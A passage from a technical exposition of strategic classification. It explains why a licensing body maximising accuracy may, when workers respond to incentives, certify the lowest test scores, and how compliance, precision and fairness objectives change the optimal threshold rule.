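In the training example, the most accurate negative threshold rule certifies scores of −1.55 or less. It certifies 6.1% of untrained workers and 0.5% of trained ones. A rule that certifies scores of 1.55 or more certifies the same 6.1% of untrained workers but 29.1% of trained ones, so it is the better rule by any of the theorems above. If the base rate stayed at the 7.5% that the negative rule induces, switching would raise accuracy from 87.0% to 89.1%. But the base rate would not stay fixed. The incentive gap would rise from −5.5 points to 23.1, so 80.1% of workers would train. The new rule would refuse most of them, and accuracy would fall to 42.0%.

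Deciding one score at a time fails for the same reason. Changing the chance of reward at one score changes the incentive gap, which changes the base rate *p*. Since *p* appears in the bracket for every score, the right decision at a score of 2 depends on what the rule does at −1.

The method still works when the designer cares only about compliance. Such a designer wants the widest possible incentive gap, which is the sum over scores of δ(*s*) × [*g*₁(*s*) − *g*₀(*s*)] and does not depend on the base rate. Jung and colleagues use this method to find the rule that minimises crime. That rule ignores a defendant's group, so the probability of guilt at its threshold can differ between groups. In models where crime rates are fixed, by contrast, the most accurate policy convicts at the same probability of guilt in every group.

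### Every rule as a point in a square

An accuracy-maximising designer needs a different argument, and Lehmann's geometric picture of testing provides most of it. Each rule is a point in a square, with its false positive rate on the horizontal axis and its true positive rate on the vertical axis. Two rules with the same rates give workers the same incentive gap, so they produce the same base rate. They also sort trained and untrained workers equally well. The designer's payoff depends only on these two things, so choosing a rule means choosing a point.

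Some points are out of reach. The body cannot certify every trained worker and no untrained ones, for example, because the test is noisy. Lehmann describes the set of points that rules can reach:

- It is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. If the body tosses a fair coin to choose between two rules, both rates land halfway between theirs, and other odds reach the rest of the line.
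- It includes the corners where the body certifies nobody and where it certifies everybody, and so it also includes the diagonal between them, where the two rates are equal.
- It is symmetric about the centre of the square, because reversing every decision of a rule turns rates of 50% and 84.1% into 50% and 15.9%.
- It is closed, so it includes its own edges.

The upper edge, also known as the ROC curve, shows the highest true positive rate for each false positive rate, so by the Neyman–Pearson lemma it consists of the positive threshold rules. The lower edge shows the lowest, so by the reversed lemma it consists of the negative threshold rules. All other rules, including bands and lotteries, lie on or between these edges. In the training example both edges curve all the way along, so no point on them lies between two other points of the region. *Bounding Neyman-Pearson Region with f-Divergences*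 (2025) proves that a rule at such a point cannot involve a lottery, because a lottery is always a mixture of two other points.

Now consider all the rules with the same incentive gap. Their points lie on a line parallel to the diagonal. Since the base rate depends only on the gap, it is the same everywhere on the line, and the designer's problem is once again one with a fixed population. Accuracy is

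base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × (1 − FPR).

With the base rate constant, this changes linearly as the point moves along the segment, so it is highest at one end. Both ends are on the edge of the region, where the threshold rules are.

In the training example, under every rule with a gap of 0.2, workers train if their cost is at most 0.8, which gives a base rate of 72.6%. The table lists four of these rules in order along the line.

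| Rule: certify... | Chance if trained | Chance if untrained | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| scores of 1.69 or more | 24.6% | 4.6% | 44.0% |
| a random 52% of those who score 0.5 or more | 36.1% | 16.1% | 49.2% |
| scores from 0.5 to 1.77 | 47.0% | 27.0% | 54.1% |
| scores of −0.69 or more | 95.4% | 75.4% | 76.0% |

Each step down the table certifies the same extra percentage of trained workers as of untrained workers. Because trained workers outnumber untrained ones by more than two to one, each step adds more correct decisions than mistakes. If most workers were untrained, accuracy would instead rise with each step up the table, and the strict cut would be the most accurate. If exactly half had trained, every rule on the line would be equally accurate. This happens in the training example at a gap of 12.5 points, where every rule, whatever its shape, is 56.3% accurate. So for any rule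 there is a threshold rule at least as good, but not necessarily a strictly better one.

The two ends of a line are thresholds of the same kind. A line with a positive gap runs above the diagonal, so it meets only the upper edge, and both ends are positive thresholds. If the gap is negative, both ends are negative thresholds. At a gap of −20 points, for example, only 0.5% of workers train, and accuracy is 75.1% if the body certifies scores of −0.69 or less and 4.9% if it certifies scores of 1.69 or less. If the gap is zero, the ends are the rule that certifies nobody and the rule that certifies everybody. The ends get closer together as the gap widens, and they meet at the largest gap possible with this test, 38.3 points, where the only rule is a positive threshold at 0.5.

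The body therefore only needs to compare thresholds. A best threshold exists because the region is closed and bounded and the payoff is continuous on it. Penn and Patty prove this property in general, counting "certify everyone" and "certify nobody" as thresholds with infinite cutoffs. The best threshold depends on how costs vary, which is the subject of the next section.

The argument is not limited to accuracy. It holds whatever value, positive or negative, the designer puts on each of the four cells of the confusion matrix, because the payoff still changes linearly along each line of constant gap. It does not apply to a designer whose payoff can peak partway along a line, such as a body that wants to certify as close as possible to half of all applicants. On the line with a gap of 0.2, the two thresholds certify 19% and 90% of applicants, and only rules between them certify half. Quotas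 raise a similar difficulty, which a later section covers.

### The two published proofs

Penn proves the result for accuracy by algebra. For any rule with a positive gap, other than the rule with the largest gap, there are exactly two positive thresholds with the same gap. One is above the score at which *g*₁ and *g*₀ are equal, and the other is below it. Penn subtracts a threshold's true positive rate from the rule's, does the same for the false positive rate, and calls the results remainders. The two remainders are equal because the gaps are equal. It follows that the threshold's accuracy minus the rule's is

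(1 − 2 × base rate) × remainder.

For the band from 0.5 to 1.77 and the cut at 1.69, the remainder is 22.4 points, and the cut is 10.1 points less accurate than the band. For the cut at −0.69, the remainder is −48.4 points, and the cut is 21.9 points more accurate than the band. Penn uses an exchange argument much like the one in the Neyman–Pearson lemma to show that the remainder is never negative for the higher cut and never positive for the lower one. One of the two cuts therefore always does at least as well as the rule. In the square, this corresponds to a rule lying between the two ends of its line.

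Penn extends the proof to designers who prefer correct decisions for both kinds of people, and to designers who prefer incorrect decisions for both. The geometric argument also covers a designer with mixed preferences, such as a college paid for each certificate it issues, which prefers to certify everyone, trained or not.

Penn and Patty allow any weights on the four cells. They divide the scores into a finite number of bins, so that a rule becomes a list of probabilities, one per bin, and ask how the designer's payoff changes when the probability for one bin rises slightly. The change has two parts, because the rule certifies more people who score in that bin and also alters the incentive gap for everyone. Penn and Patty show that both parts together come to

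*X* × (share of trained workers in the bin) − *Y* × (share of untrained workers in the bin),

where *X* and *Y* depend on the rule as a whole but are the same for every bin. The best rule certifies a bin fully if this number is positive and refuses it if the number is negative. Since the ratio of trained to untrained workers rises from each bin to the next, the sign can change only once, and the rule has a single cut. If *X* and *Y* are both positive, the body rewards high scores, as it would with a fixed population and different error costs. If both are negative, it rewards low scores. The last step makes the bins narrower and narrower and shows that the best binned rules converge to a threshold on the original scores.

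The printed formula for the part that *X* and *Y* share has errors, such as using one minus the false negative rate instead of the false negative rate. They do not affect the conclusion, which only needs *X* and *Y* to be the same in every bin. The proof also omits the case where *X* and *Y* are both zero and the condition therefore holds for any rule. The geometric argument covers that case, because some threshold always matches the best rule. The advantage of the method of bins is that it explains why the body may reward low scores, and Penn and Patty reuse it when people have a third option.

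### When the order of the scores is a real assumption

The upper edge of the region consists of cuts on the likelihood ratio, whether or not the ratio rises with the score. With two behaviours, assuming that it does loses no generality because, as Jung and colleagues note, the designer can always reorder the signals so that a higher one is stronger evidence. For example, on the test where trained workers cluster around 1, the likelihood ratio is highest at 1.33 and falls on both sides. The body can relabel each score by its distance from 1.33 and treat a smaller distance as a higher score. Scores of 0.38 and 2.29 then become the same score, and the band between them becomes everything above a single cut.

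Relabelling does not change the true and false positive rates, so it affects neither the workers' incentives nor the body's accuracy. It can still cause problems in practice, because the body must know both distributions well enough to order the scores correctly, and it must explain to a candidate with a 3 why someone with a 1 passed. Saying that the best rule is a threshold therefore means a threshold on the strength of the evidence, which is a pass mark in the ordinary sense only if higher marks are stronger evidence.

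With three behaviours, one order may not be enough. Suppose a test has three grades, and workers can train, do nothing, or only memorise past papers.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Memorised past papers | 20% | 65% | 15% |
| Did nothing | 60% | 30% | 10% |

To distinguish workers who trained from those who did nothing, the grades must be ranked low, middle, high. But a middle grade is 2.2 times as likely from someone who memorised as from someone who did nothing, and a high grade is only 1.5 times as likely, so the middle grade must rank highest to distinguish those two groups. No single order works for both comparisons. Penn and Patty therefore have to assume that one order works for all three pairs of behaviours, and even then the best rule may need two cutoffs.

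## Solving for the best rule when people choose whether to comply

Some threshold is always at least as good as any other rule, so the licensing body can limit its search to positive and negative thresholds. The Bayes formula cannot be used alone to find the best one because it leaves out how each certificate changes the incentive to train. The body has to add this effect to its calculation.

### The effect of one more certificate

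Write π for the base rate, now that it depends on the rule. Accuracy is

π × TPR + (1 − π) × (1 − FPR), where π = *F*(*r* × gap).

Suppose the body slightly raises the chance of a certificate for people who score *s*. With *g*₁(*s*) and *g*₀(*s*) again measuring how common that score is among trained and untrained workers, the direct effect on accuracy is the same bracket as for a fixed population:

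π × *g*₁(*s*) − (1 − π) × *g*₀(*s*).

The change also affects incentives. It adds *g*₁(*s*) to the true positive rate and *g*₀(*s*) to the false positive rate, so the incentive gap changes by *g*₁(*s*) − *g*₀(*s*). The base rate changes by *r* × *f*(*r* × gap) times that amount, where *f* is the density of costs. If many workers have costs near *r* × gap, they are close to indifferent about training, and a small change in the incentive changes many of their decisions.

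Each worker who switches to training also changes how often the body is right. It sorts a trained worker correctly with probability TPR and an untrained one with probability 1 − FPR, so one switch changes accuracy by the difference, TPR + FPR − 1. Multiplying the two factors gives the incentive term, written ξ (the Greek letter xi):

ξ = *r* × *f*(*r* × gap) × (TPR + FPR − 1).

The effect through incentives is ξ × [*g*₁(*s*) − *g*₀(*s*)]. Adding the direct effect and collecting terms, the body should certify a score when

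(π + ξ) × *g*₁(*s*) ≥ (1 − π + ξ) × *g*₀(*s*).

Penn and Patty use the method of bins described above to derive the general version of this condition, for any weights on the four cells of the confusion matrix. Their printed formula contains the errors mentioned earlier. For a designer who maximises accuracy, it gives TPR + FPR instead of TPR + FPR − 1, so ξ could never be negative and the condition could never favour rewarding low scores.

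### What the incentive term does to the cut

If ξ is zero, the condition becomes *g*₁(*s*)/*g*₀(*s*) ≥ (1 − π)/π, the ordinary Bayes rule. This happens when nothing is at stake, when no worker is close to indifferent, or when the rule classifies trained and untrained workers equally accurately, so that a change in the base rate does not change accuracy.

A positive ξ adds the same amount to both brackets and so brings their ratio closer to 1. In the training example, a ratio of 1 corresponds to a cut of 0.5, which gives the widest incentive gap and so the strongest incentive to train. The best positive cut therefore lies between 0.5 and the Bayes cut for the population it produces. At the optimum, 91.1% of workers train, the Bayes cut for that population is −1.83, and the best cut is −0.26.

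The compromise is almost never a cut of exactly 0.5. A small move away from 0.5 has essentially no effect on the gap, and so none on the base rate. That leaves only the direct effect on accuracy, which is zero only if exactly half the population complies. Patty and Penn (2025), in *Accuracy Is (Generically) Bad For Compliance*, use this fact to prove that the most accurate cut and the cut that maximises compliance almost always differ. Within any ordinary family of cost distributions, the exceptions have measure zero, as a single point does on a line. In the training example, a cut of 0.5 leads 98.0% of workers to train and gives an accuracy of 69.1%. Lowering the cut to 0.4 raises accuracy to 72.4% and reduces the base rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

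When ξ is negative and large enough, both brackets are negative. Dividing the condition by a negative number reverses the inequality, which becomes

*g*₁(*s*)/*g*₀(*s*) ≤ (1 − π + ξ)/(π + ξ).

The body should then certify the workers whose scores give the weakest evidence of training. This case can arise only if the rule sorts untrained workers correctly more often than it does trained ones, because otherwise ξ is not negative. If the two brackets have opposite signs, the condition holds at every score or at none, so the body should treat everyone alike.

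### Solving the training example

The condition does not give the cut directly, because π and ξ depend on the rule. In the training example, the cut also can't be found by guessing one, computing π and ξ from it, working out a new cut from the condition, and repeating, because the error keeps growing. A guess that is 0.01 too high produces a new cut about 0.02 too low. Near the best negative cut, each round multiplies the error by about eleven.

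It is safer to compute the accuracy of every cut in both families and use the condition as a check. The table gives a selection.

| Cut | Base rate if the body certifies above it | Accuracy | Base rate if the body certifies below it | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 20.4% | 22.1% | 12.1% | 85.9% |
| −1.55 | 28.8% | 33.0% | 7.5% | 87.0% |
| −1 | 53.5% | 59.6% | 1.8% | 82.6% |
| −0.26 | 91.1% | 85.2% | under 0.1% | 60.2% |
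| 0.5 | 98.0% | 69.1% | under 0.1% | 30.9% |
| 1.48 | 83.4% | 41.8% | 0.1% | 7.0% |
| 3 | 20.4% | 80.0% | 12.1% | 11.9% |

Refusing everybody is 84.1% accurate, because 15.9% of workers train regardless. The best positive threshold, −0.26, is about one percentage point better. The best negative threshold, which certifies workers who score −1.55 or less, reaches 87.0% and is the most accurate rule of any shape.

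The positive cut satisfies the condition. The base rate is 0.91. One more point of incentive gap would bring another 1.28% of the population into training, and each switch raises the chance of a correct decision by 0.50, so ξ is 0.64. The brackets are then 1.55 and 0.73. Dividing the second by the first gives 0.47, which equals the likelihood ratio at −0.26. The next table breaks down the effect of certifying slightly more people at three different scores.

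| Score | Direct effect | Effect through the base rate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +0.028 | −0.120 | −0.092 |
| −0.26 | +0.131 | −0.131 | 0 |
| 1 | +0.342 | +0.100 | +0.442 |

Most people who score −1 under this rule have trained, so certifying them would correct more mistakes than it caused. But it would also weaken the incentive to train, and the loss from that is four times as large as the gain.

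For the negative rule, the base rate is 0.07 and ξ is −1.05. The brackets are −0.98 and −0.13, and their ratio, 0.13, equals the likelihood ratio at −1.55. Both brackets are negative, so the condition requires the body to certify scores below the cut, as this rule does.

Penn and Patty report the resulting confusion matrices, as shares of all applicants.

| | Certify −0.26 or more: certified | Refused | Certify −1.55 or less: certified | Refused |
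|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 82% | 9% | about 0% | 7% |
| Untrained | 5% | 3% | 6% | 87% |

The first four figures add up to 99% because of rounding. Under the negative rule, 564 of every 10,000 applicants get a certificate but only four of those have trained, so employers would do better to hire applicants without one.

### Why certifying the lowest scores can be accurate

A noisy test reduces accuracy most when the designer is least sure beforehand who has trained. If exactly half of a fixed population had trained, the body could classify at most 69.1% of people correctly with this test. If only 7.5% had trained, it could reach 92.6%, mostly by refusing people. A designer who maximises accuracy therefore gains when nearly everyone behaves the same way, whether they train or not. In *Algorithms, Incentives, and Democracy*, Penn and Patty compare this to making a target "easier to hit".

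Pushing people towards one behaviour also lowers accuracy, because the body has to use a rule that is not the most accurate one for the resulting population. With the positive rule, the body's accuracy is 85.2%, which is 6.0 points below the 91.2% it could reach on the same population if behaviour were fixed. With the negative rule, its accuracy is 87.0% instead of 92.6%, a loss of 5.6 points. The negative rule is more accurate because it loses slightly less and leaves a population that is slightly easier to sort.

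The calculation is simplest for a body that starts by refusing everybody and then certifies a few people with the very lowest scores, almost all of whom are untrained. If it certifies 1% of untrained workers, it wrongly certifies about 0.84% of the population. But the prospect of a certificate without training also leads 1.94% of the population to stop training. These workers would have trained and been refused, which is an error. Now they are untrained and nearly all of them are refused, which is correct. Accuracy therefore rises at first by about 1.1 points for each 1% of untrained workers certified. The gain shrinks as the rule grows more generous, and it reaches zero at a score cutoff of −1.55.

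This also explains why the body rewards the lowest scores rather than a random selection of people or a band in the middle. Penn and Patty's lecture slides, *Algorithmic Classification*, describe a negative threshold as the "cheapest" way to induce non-compliance. The ratio of trained to untrained workers is lowest among people with the lowest scores, so certifying them puts training at the greatest disadvantage for a given number of mistaken certificates.

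This can happen even if no one in the model wants an untrained workforce. The body values a correct refusal exactly as much as a correct certificate and has no preference about how many people train. Penn points out that such a rule violates what she calls score monotonicity, the principle that stronger evidence of compliance should never reduce a person's chance of reward. She adds that in law the violation could look like arbitrary discrimination.

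Such a rule could work in practice only under two conditions. First, the body must commit to it, because after the test it could be right 92.5% of the time by refusing everyone and would be tempted to do so. Second, people must be unable to lower their scores at will. In the model, a worker's behaviour and luck determine the score, but in a real examination anyone can hand in a blank paper. If every applicant did, all of them would get certificates, the rule would give nobody a reason to train or not to train, and accuracy would fall to 15.9%. The argument is more plausible for scores that people cannot easily lower, such as a risk score computed from records that other parties keep.

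### When each kind of rule wins

The most accurate rule depends on the starting base rate (the share who comply without any incentive), the stakes, and the spread of costs. When costs follow a bell curve, the last two combine into one number, the stakes divided by the standard deviation of costs. Doubling the spread then has the same effect as halving the stakes, if the starting base rate stays the same.

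The table gives the most accurate rule for the test in the training example. The standard deviation of costs is 0.5 throughout, and the mean cost is 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75.

| Starting base rate | Certificate worth 2 | Worth 4 | Worth 6 | Worth 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30.9% | positive, 77.8% | positive, 88.9% | positive, 93.5% | positive, 97.5% |
| 15.9% | negative, 84.2% | negative, 87.0% | positive, 91.5% | positive, 96.9% |
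| 6.7% | refuse everybody, 93.3% | negative, 93.3% | negative, 93.9% | positive, 96.3% |

A high starting base rate favours positive rules and a low one favours negative rules, because in each case fewer people need persuading. When the starting rate is already very low, a negative rule can gain little. In the bottom row at stakes of 4, the best negative rule beats refusing everybody by less than 0.05 points.

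The boundary between a negative rule and refusing everybody follows from the calculation with the first few certificates. For bell-shaped costs, and a starting base rate below one half, refusing everybody is better than every negative threshold if

*r* × *f*(0) ≤ 1 − *F*(0).

For each 1% of untrained workers the body begins to certify, the left side gives the percentage of the population deterred from training, and the right side gives the percentage certified by mistake. In the training example, the boundary is at stakes of 1.74. Below that, too few workers respond for deterrence to be worthwhile.

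Positive rules are better at high stakes because they produce the same size of gap with fewer errors. A cut of −1.2 produces a gap of 10.1 points in either direction, depending on whether the body certifies above or below it. Certifying above it wrongly refuses 1.4% of trained workers, while certifying below it wrongly certifies 11.5% of untrained ones. A negative rule deters training only by making mistakes, whereas a positive rule with a low cut encourages training mainly by correctly refusing untrained workers. The negative rule can still be better at moderate stakes because it needs a much smaller gap. In the training example, the best negative rule has a gap of 5.5 points, compared with 29.4 for the best positive rule. As the stakes grow, a small gap is enough to persuade nearly everyone, and the positive rule becomes better because it makes fewer errors per point of gap. In the middle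 row, this change happens between stakes of 4.5 and 5.

This advantage depends on the test, and it is large here because very low scores come almost entirely from untrained workers. In *Algorithms, Incentives, and Democracy*, Penn and Patty use a cruder signal that takes only two values and is right three times in four. Each point of negative incentive then adds 1.5 points of errors among non-compliers, and each point of positive incentive adds half a point of errors among compliers, a ratio of only three to one. They set the stakes at 10 and the standard deviation of costs at 1. When the mean cost is 0, half the population complies without any incentive, and the most accurate rule raises this to 97%. When the mean cost is 1, 16% comply without any incentive, and the most accurate rule lowers this to 8%. Accuracy is just under 90% in both cases. Because a signal with two values allows no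 intermediate cutoffs, the best rules reward some people at random.

Smaller differences between populations can also change whether the most accurate rule raises or lowers compliance. The lecture slides compare populations with mean costs of 0.5 and 0.75, using the continuous test with stakes of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. For the first population, the most accurate rule is a positive threshold at −0.2, which raises compliance from 31% to 85%. For the second, it is a negative threshold at −1.4, which lowers compliance from 23% to 13%. Penn calculates that in the second case the best positive rule is 78.7% accurate and the negative rule is 80.1% accurate. The 80.1% figure uses a base rate rounded to 13%. Without the rounding it is 79.8%, so the margin is about one point. Penn and Patty also state in the slides that for any stakes and any signal quality, there are two cost distributions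 such that the most accurate rule raises compliance under one and lowers it under the other.

The spread of costs can also change which rule is best. If 1/2 were the variance of costs in the training example instead of the standard deviation, the positive rule would win by 81.4% to 80.0%. Penn and Patty's published result, in which the negative rule wins, therefore depends on the narrower spread. A licensing body that estimated the spread from a survey could easily make an error of this size and choose a rule that pushes workers the wrong way.

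### How a solution goes wrong

A search that moves the cut in small steps and keeps each change that helps can miss the best cut. In the training example, the accuracy of positive cuts is 85.2% at −0.26, falls to 41.8% at 1.48, and rises back towards 84.1% as the cut increases and the body refuses almost everyone. If the body starts from any cut above 1.48, including the 2.17 it would have chosen from its original survey, each small increase improves accuracy, so it ends up certifying nobody. The trial-and-error method of Zrnic and colleagues, described earlier, assumes a convex loss to avoid this problem, but the loss here is not convex.

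It is also a mistake to stop once the derivative is zero, because it is zero at the local minimum too. At a cut of 1.48, the brackets are −0.39 and −1.06, and their ratio, 2.7, equals the likelihood ratio at the cut, as it should at an optimum. But both brackets are negative, so the condition requires the body to certify scores below 1.48, and this rule certifies those above it. The designer has to check the inequality on both sides of the cut.

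A program that adjusts the chance of reward separately at every score can also stall when the base rate is exactly one half and ξ is exactly −0.5. Both brackets are then zero, so no small change at any score affects accuracy. A rule that certifies a random 52% of people who score −0.5 or more comes very close to meeting these conditions. Its accuracy is 56%, and a program that used only the slope would stall there.

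People trained on fixed populations, where a negative threshold is never sensible, tend to search only positive thresholds. In the training example, this loses 1.8 points of accuracy. Searching only a grid of ordinary pass marks can lose far more, because it leaves out refusing everybody. In the bottom row of the table above, where the stakes are 4, the best ordinary pass mark is 80.9% accurate, while refusing everybody is 93.3% accurate.

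The opposite mistake is to include negative cuts and then choose by accuracy alone. For every 10,000 applicants, the negative rule makes 177 more correct decisions than the positive one, but it leaves about 750 trained workers instead of about 9,100. Accuracy does not reflect this difference, so the designer should always report the base rate beside it, along with what the base rate would be without any incentive.

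Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, turn this comparison into a test called aligned incentives. A rule passes if compliance in every group is at least as high as it would be without the rule. In the training example, the base rate must be at least 15.9%. The negative rule fails because its base rate is 7.5%, while refusing everybody just passes. The most accurate rule that passes is the positive threshold at −0.26, so a licensing body that required the test would lose 1.8 points of accuracy.

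## How the designer's objective changes the rule

A licensing body that requires aligned incentives still maximises accuracy, but chooses from fewer rules. It could instead maximise something else. A trained worker with a certificate and an untrained worker without one add equally to accuracy, but the body may value these results differently.

Penn and Patty let the designer put any value on each cell of the confusion matrix. They write *A*₁ for a true positive, *A*₀ for a false negative, *B*₁ for a true negative and *B*₀ for a false positive. The letter *A* stands for people who complied and *B* for people who did not, and the subscript is 1 when the decision is correct. The designer's average payoff is

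π × [TPR × *A*₁ + (1 − TPR) × *A*₀] + (1 − π) × [FPR × *B*₀ + (1 − FPR) × *B*₁].

Here are four objectives in this notation.

| Objective | Trained, certified (*A*₁) | Trained, refused (*A*₀) | Untrained, refused (*B*₁) | Untrained, certified (*B*₀) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Compliance | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimum precision *p* | 1 − *p* | 0 | 0 | −*p* |
| Predatory | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

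A compliance designer wants as many workers as possible to train and does not care who gets a certificate. Precision is the share of certificate holders who trained, and a minimum-precision designer wants to certify only people who are at least *p* likely to have trained. This designer gains 1 − *p* from certifying someone who trained and loses *p* from certifying someone who did not. Certifying a person who trained with probability *q* therefore brings *q* − *p* on average, which is negative when *q* is below *p*. A predatory designer wants people to break the rule and be caught.

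On a fixed population, only two differences matter: *A*₁ − *A*₀, the gain from certifying a trained worker, and *B*₁ − *B*₀, the gain from refusing an untrained one. Accuracy and a minimum precision of one half give these the same relative weight, so they lead to the same cut. The two objectives differ once people respond, because workers then move between the trained and untrained groups. Doubling all four payoffs, or adding 1 to each, never changes which rule is best. Doubling the payoffs for a minimum precision of one half and then adding 1 to each gives *A*₁ = 2, *A*₀ = 1, *B*₁ = 1 and *B*₀ = 0, which is accuracy plus a bonus of 1 for every trained worker.

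The next table gives the best rule for each objective in the training example. The last column is the value of the certificate minus the cost of training, averaged over all workers, with a refusal counted as zero.

| Objective | Certify scores of... | Share who train | Accuracy | Workers' average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −1.55 or less | 7.5% | 87.0% | 0.26 |
| Accuracy, positive thresholds only | −0.26 or more | 91.1% | 85.2% | 3.11 |
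| Minimum precision of 50% | −0.06 or more | 95.1% | 83.7% | 2.93 |
| Minimum precision of 80% | 0.10 or more | 96.8% | 80.7% | 2.77 |
| Compliance | 0.5 or more | 98.0% | 69.1% | 2.27 |
| Predatory | −1.55 or less | 7.5% | 87.0% | 0.26 |

The accurate body and the predatory body choose practically the same rule. The negative rule certifies almost no trained workers, so nearly all its correct decisions are refusals of untrained workers, and the predatory body counts only those refusals.

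A minimum-precision body that commits to its rule is stricter than its minimum requires. With *p* at 80%, it sets the cut at 0.10, where a worker has trained with probability 95%, and refuses workers just below. Without commitment, it would certify anyone more than 80% likely to have trained. Commitment makes it stricter because it also takes into account the workers who train for fear of refusal. Under the committed rule, 98% of certificate holders have trained.

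### Maximising compliance

Jung and colleagues solve the problem for a designer who cares only about compliance, an adjudicator who wants as little crime as possible. In their paper "positive" means found guilty, so a false positive is an innocent person convicted, whereas in the licensing example it is an untrained worker with a certificate. The incentive gap is the same under either definition, so their proof also applies to licensing. The base rate never falls as the gap widens, and each score adds δ(*s*) × [*g*₁(*s*) − *g*₀(*s*)] to the gap whatever the rule does at other scores. The designer should therefore certify wherever *g*₁(*s*) ≥ *g*₀(*s*) and refuse everywhere else.

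When higher scores are stronger evidence, this is a positive threshold at the point where the two densities cross, which is 0.5 in the training example.

The cut that maximises compliance depends on neither the cost distribution nor the value of the certificate, so a body with this objective needs to know only its own test. A body that maximises accuracy can choose a rule that pushes workers the wrong way if it misjudges how much costs vary. However, the compliance-maximising cut of 0.5 wrongly refuses 30.9% of trained workers, or about 3,000 people in every 10,000 applicants.

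The compliance-maximising cut is the same for two groups that have different costs but the same score distributions for trained and untrained members. Both groups therefore have the same true and false positive rates, although one may still train more than the other. These equal error rates result from the designer's aim of maximising compliance, as the designer in this model places no value on fairness itself. Starting from individual welfare, Patty and Penn (2023) make the related point that groups facing equal error rates also face equal incentives. They define two notions of fairness, envy freeness and prejudice freeness, and give conditions under which the first is equivalent to equal error rates and the second to equal precision.

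Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, and separately Chouldechova, proved that under mild conditions no rule can equalise false positive rates, false negative rates and precision across groups all at once. Jung and colleagues argue that if people respond to the rule and the designer wants to reduce crime, equal precision is the one to give up.

Their result also affects how a regulator should look for discrimination. A common method, the outcome test, compares the people right at the cutoff in each group. The cutoff is at the crossing point, where trained and untrained workers are equally likely to get the score, so the probability that a worker there has trained equals the group's base rate. If 92% of one group train and 88% of another, workers at the cutoff are more likely to have trained in the first group. The outcome test therefore suggests that the body holds the first group to a higher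 standard, though both groups face the same cutoff. Jung and colleagues recommend comparing error rates instead, which is easier because the regulator doesn't have to identify the people at the cutoff. The regulator still has to find out what people did, including those the rule turned down.

### Unequal inspection and unequal tests

The basic result assumes that the adjudicator sees a score for everyone. Jung and colleagues extend it, building on work by Nicola Persico, by letting police decide whom to inspect. The adjudicator commits to a rule, the police divide a limited number of inspections between two groups, and people decide whether to offend. Only people the police inspect can be found guilty, so deterrence in a group is the inspection rate multiplied by the gap. The police want as many successful inspections as possible, so they search the group with the higher crime rate until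 the two groups' rates are equal.

The adjudicator should still use the rule with the widest gap for both groups. If it used a rule with a narrower gap for one group, it could switch to the widest-gap rule, and the police could then move a few inspections from that group to the other while still deterring the first group more than before. Crime would fall in both groups. Error rates among inspected people are therefore equal across groups, even if the police inspect one group far more often.

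Whether police who aim for successful inspections divide them well depends on whether deterrence has diminishing returns. Suppose there are two identical groups and enough inspections to cover half of all the people in them. Crime in a group is 30% with no inspections, 20% if police inspect half its members and 14% if they inspect everyone. Splitting the inspections evenly gives 20% crime in both groups, which is better than the 22% average from concentrating them on one group. If inspecting half a group instead reduced its crime rate only to 26%, the even split would give 26% and concentration would still give 22%, but the police would still choose the even split. Jung and colleagues prove that when the groups' response curves are shifted copies of each other, the police choose the best division if returns are diminishing and the worst if they are increasing.

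A test may also be less accurate for some groups than for others. Suppose a second group of workers, as large as the first and with the same costs, takes the licensing test in a foreign language, so that its scores have a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1. The widest possible gap for this group is 19.7 points, compared with 38.3 for the first. The table shows how different fairness requirements affect a body that wants to maximise training.

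| Requirement | First group: share who train | Second group: share who train |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 71.9% |
| Same false positive rate | 97.8% | 71.8% |
| Same incentive gap | 71.9% | 71.9% |

Equalising the false positive rate loses almost nothing here. When the gap is equalised instead, the first group loses 26 points and the second gains nothing, because the body can only weaken the stronger incentive. Jung and colleagues prove that this order holds whenever scores in both groups are shifted and stretched versions of the same bell-like distribution and the test is more informative for one group. Equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates both lead to less crime than equal gaps, and all three lead to more crime than having no requirement. If the distribution is also symmetric, equalising either error rate leads to the same crime rate.

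Outside that family the order can change. If one group's noise is the mirror image of the other's, the widest gap is the same for both, and the rule that minimises crime equalises gaps but not error rates. A designer could also require equal crime rates. Jung and colleagues show that, when one group is more inclined to offend, this requirement does better than equal gaps only if the test is sufficiently more informative about that group. Otherwise the adjudicator has to weaken deterrence in the other group until its crime rate rises to match.

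Jung and colleagues accept that police will rarely inspect groups at exactly equal rates and that tests will rarely be equally good for everyone. They reason that if people respond rationally and a crime-minimising rule has unequal error rates, the cause lies in how scores are collected or produced, so a designer should look there before adjusting the classifier.

### Objectives that never reward the lowest scores

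A compliance designer always uses a positive threshold, while an accuracy designer may use a negative one. Penn and Patty look for the property of an objective that decides this. They prove that a negative threshold with a finite cut is never optimal if three conditions hold, apart from the trivial case in which all four payoffs are equal:

- *A*₁ ≥ *B*₀. Among certified people, the designer likes a trained one at least as much as an untrained one.
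- *A*₀ ≥ *B*₁. The same is true among refused people.
- *A*₁ ≥ *A*₀ or *B*₁ ≥ *B*₀. The designer does not prefer the wrong decision for both kinds of people.

The explanation of the theorem joins the last two inequalities with "and", but the formal statement and the proof require only one. The difference matters for a college that earns the same fee for every certificate. It prefers to certify untrained workers, so *B*₁ ≥ *B*₀ fails. The college still meets the other conditions, and its best rule is to certify everyone.

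The proof shows that certifying everyone or certifying no one must be better than any negative threshold. One way to see this is to compare the threshold with a lottery that ignores scores. Suppose the negative threshold certifies 6% of untrained workers and 1% of trained ones, and that *A*₁ ≥ *A*₀. Replace it with a lottery that certifies 6% of everybody. The lottery gives no incentive either way, so some workers whom the threshold discouraged now train. The lottery affects three sets of workers:

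- Workers who do not train under either rule have the same 6% chance as before.
- Workers who train under both rules get certificates more often, which the designer likes because *A*₁ ≥ *A*₀.
- Workers who now train have the same 6% chance as before. The designer values them at least as much whether they are certified or refused, because *A*₁ ≥ *B*₀ and *A*₀ ≥ *B*₁.

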